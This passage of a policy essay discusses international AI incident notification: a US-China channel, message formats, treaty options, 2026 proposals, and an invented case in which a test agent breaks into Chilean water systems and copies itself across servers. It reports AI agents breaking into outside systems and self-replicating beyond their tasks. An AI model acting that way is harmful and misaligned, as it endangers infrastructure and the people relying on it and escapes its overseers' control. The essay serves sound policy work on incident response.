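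Competition is a more immediate danger to the channel. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The leaders met anyway, which is encouraging, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the rapprochement as fragile. China has suspended contacts over a political dispute before, cancelling several military meetings and halting climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

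### Staffing, threshold and response

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the threshold for an alert was unclear and that public statements did not name the channel's staff or explain what would happen after an alert.

Bessent has been the most prominent American spokesman for the channel, but his department also negotiates over trade. A duty officer there might hesitate to admit an accident the day before tariff talks. The American nuclear centre is in the State Department. Which department hosts the office matters less than whether it can reach AI developers within minutes and stay open when the two governments have broken off other talks.

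Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" lets the sender decide which incidents qualify. The broad trigger suggested above would probably be too demanding for two rivals at first. They could begin by reporting events that the other side might mistake for an attack, such as an AI agent entering a power grid, a hospital network, a bank's payment system or a military computer. Each government has a direct interest in reporting these, because the other may retaliate if it isn't warned. They could later add incidents involving stolen or self-copying models.

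Espionage complicates even this narrow threshold, because both countries spy on each other's computers and will not announce it. The agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a similar problem by leaving surveillance legal and regulating only dangerous behaviour. An AI channel could likewise cover only actions that no government had ordered. Officials would still have to check with their own intelligence services before sending a notice, or they might report a secret operation as an accident. That check needs a short deadline, because intelligence services are likely to answer slowly.

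An alert should lead to a fixed sequence of messages. The sequence suggested below combines the duties of 1971 with the fixed formats of 1987.

| Message | Sender | Content | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The government of the country where the AI system is run | Time, systems entered, known effects, whether the operator has stopped the system | Acknowledgement within 15 minutes |
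| Question | The government that sees a suspicious intrusion | Time, effects and the addresses used by the intruder | "Ours", "not ours" or "checking" within 6 hours |
| Update | Either | Corrections and new facts, under the same number | Acknowledgement |
| Request | Either | One specific action, such as blocking an account or preserving logs | "Done", "refused" or "in progress" |
| Closure | Both, separately | A statement that no copy is known to be running | None |
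| Test | Either, at random times every day | A marked exercise message | Acknowledgement within 15 minutes |

Questions from the victim are as important as notices from the developer's government. A developer may not notice a break-in by its own agent for some time, as with Australia's Medicare portal, so its government may have nothing to report until the victim asks. Asking reveals that the victim has detected the intrusion, but the victim doesn't have to say how. The addresses involved are often enough for a developer to search its own logs.

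The six-hour limit is a compromise. Developers may need longer to search millions of records, but "checking" is an acceptable first answer and lets the other side know that the search has started. An honest reply of "not ours" would also be useful, since criminals and other governments can route an attack through American or Chinese servers.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists on the 1987 model

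Al-Sayed sees two merits in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. First, they let adversaries explain actions that could otherwise lead to war. AI agents might take such actions by breaking into critical infrastructure, or into networks that also serve nuclear forces. The danger is greater because the 2022 US nuclear policy review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very severe effects. Second, fixed formats force governments to settle technical and organisational questions. For example, a form with a field for "operator" requires both sides to decide whether the operator is the developer, the customer or the cloud provider.

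But the centres were built for states that report their own actions. The Russian government knows when it is about to launch a missile because its own officers launch it. The most capable AI systems, however, belong to private companies, and the US government encourages but does not require developers to share their models before release. Some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore considers a channel on the 1987 model pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable, and warns that a channel between states could draw attention away from the developers whose safety failures caused an incident.

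The objection about information is sound, but a channel would still be useful. Even a government that knows nothing about an incident can pass on a question from Beijing and ask American companies to search their logs. It can also forward reports that companies make voluntarily, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made to the EU. A channel would work much better if companies had a legal duty to report incidents, but the two countries can set one up without waiting for that law. Failing to answer a question from China might even persuade Congress to pass it.

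Regulation would not remove the problem in China either, because Chinese developers have released many powerful models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country modifies one and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer will have no logs of the attack. China could still use the channel to send technical advice on how the model behaves, but it would be misleading to call the incident either "ours" or "not ours".

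### The case against such channels

Sceptics can point to a long record of unanswered calls. Governments tend to use hotlines when relations are good and ignore them in a crisis, when they are needed. Governments can also use the lines to make threats. In June 1967, two days after Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria. A channel may also give leaders false confidence, leading them to allow riskier tests because they think they can explain any accident.

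AI adds a new opportunity for deception, because a government that deliberately attacked its rival could claim that an AI agent got out of control. Such false notices would make true ones less credible. Suppose a victim initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that the other government would send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one after 20 per cent of attacks. A notice then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. If false notices follow 60 per cent of attacks, the chance rises only to 57 per cent. If they follow 80 per cent, it stays at 50 per cent, because a notice is equally likely after an accident or an attack.

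The channel therefore depends on making false notices damaging to the sender, which its designers can help to do. A notice is believable if it arrives before the victim has discovered the intrusion, because an attacker would lose surprise by sending it. A notice that lists every account and address the agent used is also believable, because the victim can then shut the agent out. A spy service could still send such a notice, but only by giving up its own operation. A vague message that arrives only after the victim has complained is much less believable.

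Silence can also mislead the victim. With the first set of figures, a victim who receives no notice would put the chance of an accident at only 20 per cent, and might retaliate. But developers often don't know what their agents have done. If only 30 per cent of accidents lead to a notice, the chance of an accident after silence is about 47 per cent, close to the initial estimate. The two governments should therefore tell each other in advance how limited their monitoring is, so that neither treats silence as proof of guilt. The limits of monitoring are another reason to let the victim send a question.

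Contact has also worked as intended in some cases. Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021, after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley testified that the calls were meant to reassure Beijing that none was coming. China took both calls, though it refused Austin's two years later. Nobody can show that the calls prevented a war, because China might have done nothing anyway. But such calls require almost no resources, and a mistaken retaliation against a power grid could kill people who had no part in the accident. A channel would be worth keeping even if it prevented a mistake like that only very rarely.

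## Choosing the legal form and host of an AI arrangement

The United States and China agreed on their AI channel through two short announcements that create no legal duties. Governments that want a wider arrangement have four main options. They could negotiate a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. They could sign a pledge, which is not legally binding but which companies can also sign. Their agencies could adopt a technical protocol, such as a common form and a list of telephone numbers, usually without asking parliament. Or the members of an existing body, such as the UN, could vote to give it the task.

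| Form | Speed | Coverage | Enforceability | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Usually years, plus time for ratification | States that join; companies only through national law | Binding, but penalties are rare | Hard, unless members can update technical annexes separately |
| Non-binding pledge | Days to months | Any government or company willing to sign | None beyond embarrassment | Easy; the signatories publish a new text |
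| Protocol between agencies | Weeks to months | The agencies that sign | Weak; agencies have only the powers that national law gives them | Easy; officials exchange letters |
| Added mandate for an existing body | Months to years | All members, unless they can opt out | Depends on the body's founding treaty | Moderate; members must vote again |

### How long negotiations take

| Instrument | Starting point | Adoption | Time taken | In force |
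|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification and assistance treaties | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 months | October 1986 and February 1987 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl, April 1986 | June 1994 | 8 years | October 1996 |
| Revised health regulations (IHR) | Mandate from the World Health Assembly, May 1995 | May 2005 | 10 years | June 2007 |
| Financial Stability Board | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | April 2009 | 7 months | At once |
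| Amendments to the IHR | Mandate, May 2022 | June 2024 | 2 years | September 2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | 3½ years | Not yet |

The subject of the negotiation explains these differences better than the seriousness of the disaster does, since COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl. Government experts drafted both 1986 treaties in four weeks that summer, starting from existing IAEA guidelines. The treaties didn't require states to change how they ran their reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does concern how states run reactors, took eight years, although it followed the same accident and came out of the same agency. An AI agreement confined to incidents should therefore be much quicker to negotiate than one on how companies may build their models.

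Work on the new health regulations had gone on for eight years when SARS broke out, and it finished in two more. The Pandemic Agreement was harder because it also deals with who gets vaccines. States cannot sign it until the Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the products made from them. In May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators another year to finish the annex. If they need the whole year, signing will begin about five and a half years after the decision to negotiate. Countries changed the existing regulations faster, partly because amendments bind every party that doesn't reject them within a fixed period, without ratification.

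These examples make negotiations look more successful than they usually are, because all of them produced an agreed text. Talks on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

A treaty negotiated quickly can also be hard to improve. The nuclear notification treaty still has its 1986 wording, including the undefined threshold that let governments argue over the ruthenium cloud. Reactors have changed little since then, but a list of dangerous AI abilities could be out of date within a year. An AI treaty could put the basic duty to notify in its main text and the criteria that trigger it in an annex. Changes to the annex could then take effect for every state that doesn't object, as in the health regulations.

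### Preparing the text before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argue that binding agreements on AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. A crisis might briefly weaken this resistance, as Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crash did, so governments should have draft agreements ready.

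Chatham House recommends that states settle a draft agreement's scope, main obligations and key terms now, and leave disputes over enforcement and cost-sharing for later. The draft should use existing enforcement mechanisms and consist of separate modules, because nobody knows whether a future crisis will involve a pathogen, a financial crash or a runaway agent. The paper's model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators. A full draft of the amendment had existed for years before governments were ready to agree.

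The Kigali example is weaker than it looks, because governments first proposed such an amendment in 2009 and adopted it seven years later without a sudden disaster to prompt them. The 1986 treaties support the argument better. Chatham House itself treats COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, and crises that produced nothing lasting are easy to overlook when choosing case studies. Officials might also use a draft prepared in advance as an excuse to wait. But a few lawyers can write one in months, and it would be very useful if the occasion came.

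The argument about deadlock also applies less to notification than to regulation, because a first notice contains no model weights and requires no inspection. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about incidents despite disagreeing on almost everything else in AI governance.

Chatham House proposes preparing for AI emergencies before any treaty is in place. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) write protocols for cross-border incidents, and that the international network of AI institutes host teams of experts who could help during an emergency. In a 2025 review of proposed AI treaties, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten go further, proposing that the same network oversee audits of the largest models and have authority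 to pause development. Hosting expert teams is the more realistic role for the network, because a government can lend an expert to another country without giving up control over its own companies.

### The proposals on the table

#### Singapore's reporting pilot

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission jointly asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

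Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for the reporting part on 28 October, at an online meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely. Wong wants reports, including reports of near misses, from developers and from the governments and businesses that use AI. Small groups of countries from different regions would lead the work.

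Participation in the proposed pilot would be voluntary, and countries could protect security and commercial secrets. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway promised expert talks without a timetable, but not that the pilot had been accepted.

Reports from users would help because developers may not notice what their agents do elsewhere. But the pilot is designed for studying incidents afterwards, so it won't necessarily alert anyone immediately. Its categories would also have to be narrow. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024, based on the OECD's monitoring of the news. That is about 22 a day, and few of them can have needed an urgent response abroad.

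Singapore sees the pilot as a first step. Its foreign minister had already raised the possibility of a new international institution in September (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). In October, Wong called for a global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026). At a closed meeting in Singapore that month, countries also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-enabled cyber attacks faster (Ng, *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*, 2026).

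#### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and so did Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

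The signatories promise to build early warning systems, and developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and name no contact points. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

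The passage has one advantage over the American state laws. It covers "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, so a break-in could qualify before anyone was hurt. The signatories would have a usable protocol if they added a form, a deadline and a list of telephone numbers.

The declaration also shows how easily governments can revise a pledge. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the signatories and no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, which the Canadian text does not. Negotiating that change in a treaty might have taken months. Two governments can act just as quickly. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway issued the Cabinet Office's *United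 Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security among other subjects.

#### The UN call

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The framework could start with an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

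Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the UN's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Despite this political interest, the secretary-general cannot open negotiations without the member states, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. Among the agreements in the table above, only the 1986 treaties and the Financial Stability Board took less than a year, and both followed a disaster. A framework on testing and oversight would be closer in subject to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. States could probably agree on incident notices within Guterres's deadline if they separated these from the rest of the framework.

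#### American resistance and Chinese support

The Trump administration opposes global AI regulation. In September President Donald Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The administration's objection has some force, because many of the countries that would write global rules have no frontier developers and would bear little of the burden, and because rules that take years to change could make today's mistakes hard to correct.

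China supports a larger role for the UN and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also favour a UN-centred system, arguing that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders. Supporting a UN framework is fairly easy for China while the United States blocks one. A better test of its commitment to coordination would be whether it accepts a duty to tell countries other than the United States about accidents at Chinese companies.

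### Whether AI resembles a reactor, a virus or a cyber attack

The choice of host depends on what AI incidents most resemble. If they are like nuclear accidents, a specialised agency should receive notices from governments. If they are like epidemics, every country has to be a member, and the host needs to consider reports from doctors and journalists as well as ministries. If they are like cyber incidents, technicians should contact one another directly.

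Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a few known operators run equipment whose failure could hurt people abroad. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that the public trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. But governments license reactors and can send inspectors into them, whereas the United States does not license frontier models. A reactor also stays in one place and its radiation reveals an accident, while a model can be copied and moved.

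The nuclear treaty also offered a fairer exchange than an AI agreement would. More than 20 countries ran power reactors in 1986, so a government that promised to warn its neighbours could expect warnings in return. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so other countries would receive far more notices than they sent. Those countries could still contribute, because they host data centres and their hospitals and companies may hold the first evidence of an incident. They would also send a larger share of the notices if more people ran powerful open models on their own machines.

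Epidemics are a better comparison for anything that copies itself. If an infection doubles every three days, a three-day delay doubles the number of cases. An AI agent that could copy itself every six hours would go from one copy to 4,096 (2¹²) in those three days. In practice, it would run out of suitable computers much sooner, because the largest models need expensive servers that belong to relatively few companies. Those companies can also switch the servers off, which makes AI easier to contain than a virus. The comparison is misleading about sharing, because laboratories publish a virus's genome so that others can develop tests, whereas publishing a dangerous model's weights would spread the model itself.

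Cyber security offers a partial template for an AI arrangement, because most of the incidents of 2026 were break-ins, the evidence is in the same logs, and the same people respond. But a cyber team normally looks for a security flaw to repair, as Services Australia did after OpenAI's email. Repairing one flaw doesn't remove the agent's ability to find another, and a cyber team would be of limited use if a model had helped somebody make a pathogen. Governments also carry out cyber attacks themselves, which gives them a reason to keep what they know secret. An AI arrangement that copied the cyber system unchanged would have a good network of technicians but no duty to warn anyone.

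An AI agreement should therefore take its duty to notify from the nuclear treaty and its technicians from cyber security, while the health regulations offer a way to use unofficial reports. Secrecy is a problem under all three models. The nuclear treaty left out weapons, and an AI agreement would probably have to leave out military systems to get the leading states to join.

### A minimal arrangement

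A first version could combine the quicker legal forms and prepare for a treaty:

1. National agencies adopt the sample trigger clause and the model first notice as a protocol.
2. Governments, developers and cloud providers sign a short pledge to use them, and not to use a first notice as evidence against its sender.
3. Each government names a staffed contact point and gives some authority at home the power to order the steps in the table of response actions.
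4. Three national cyber centres in different time zones share a duty desk, each working eight hours of the day. The desk sends a bare alert to all UN members, while full notices go only to the states affected.
5. Diplomats draft a treaty with the same content and keep it ready.

No existing AI forum could host the whole arrangement. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) could keep the list of contact points because every state already belongs to the UN, but it is a policy office and would need new staff to handle alerts at night. The network of AI institutes has the experts but excludes China. Dividing the work between the two would mean more handovers, but governments could start without founding a new organisation. The US-China channel could stay separate, provided its staff copied notices about other countries to the desk.

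### An invented incident over three days

In this invented incident, an American developer is testing an agent on servers rented in Malaysia. The agent is supposed to plan pump schedules for a simulated water company, but it gets into the computer systems of a real one in Chile. The developer's monitoring raises the alarm at 6 pm on a Friday in San Francisco, which is 11 pm in Santiago and 10 am on Saturday in Kuala Lumpur. All three governments have joined the arrangement.

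| Hour | What happens | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring flags the agent's login to an outside system | Nobody is watching on a Friday evening, or the engineer thinks the system is part of the test |
| 1 | The engineer stops the agent, saves its logs and identifies the Chilean company | Stopping an expensive test requires a manager who is on a plane |
| 2 | The developer sends the first notice to the American contact point, with the cause given as "unknown", and telephones the Malaysian cloud provider | Lawyers hold the notice until they know whether the company is liable |
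| 3 | The American office forwards the notice to Chile and Malaysia, and the duty desk alerts other countries | The duty officer sees no injuries and decides it can wait until Monday |
| 4 | Chile's contact point reaches the water company's night operator | The notice stays in a ministry's inbox |
| 5 | The operator finds altered pump schedules and switches to manual control. A second water company finds the same changes | The operator restores the settings and deletes the access records |
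| 7 | Using records from Chile, the developer discovers a second copy of the agent on another customer's account in Malaysia | The developer relies on the agent's own log, which doesn't mention the copy |
| 9 | The cloud provider isolates the second copy | The account belongs to somebody else, so the provider waits for a court order |
| 12 | The governments separately answer the same factual questions. Two believe that no copy is running, but Malaysia reports traces of a third | All three repeat the developer's assurances |
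| 20 | A Chilean newspaper reports an American cyber attack. Washington tells Santiago that no government ordered the intrusion | The American office is still waiting for its intelligence services |
| 30 | Another Malaysian provider finds the third copy, which is idle, and isolates it | This provider never signed the pledge and ignores the request to search |
| 48 | Both water companies return to automatic control after checking their systems | They had already reconnected on Saturday, before anyone found the third copy |
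| 60 | Chilean investigators receive the logs that concern Chilean systems | The developer calls the logs a trade secret, or the US government classifies them |
| 72 | The three governments separately declare the response over | Chile refuses to close the case without the remaining logs |

The timetable is optimistic because it assumes that everyone answers the telephone on a weekend. Regular drills could prevent several of the possible delays, such as a notice being left in a ministry's inbox or an operator deleting records. The protocol addresses others by requiring the American duty officer to forward a notice even when nobody is hurt.

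Drills and protocols won't help at hour 9 if Malaysian law requires a court order, at hour 30 when a company that has signed nothing must search its machines, or at hour 60 when Chile needs logs from the United States. National law has to settle these questions beforehand. A treaty would be most valuable here because it could oblige every member to pass such laws, but governments can also pass them now without one.

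A delay by the lawyers at hour 2 could do the most damage. If they held the notice for a day and the later steps slipped by the same amount, the notice would leave San Francisco at hour 26 and the second copy would run until hour 33 instead of hour 9. If the newspaper still published at hour 20, Chileans would read about an American attack on their water supply before their government had heard from Washington.

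The United States might also refuse to take part. The developer would then have to notify Chile and Malaysia directly, which it could do with the same form and contact list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft might agree to this, since they signed the Paris Call when their government did not. Google and Meta did not sign, and if the agent belonged to one of them, Chile might not learn of the intrusion until the water pressure fell.
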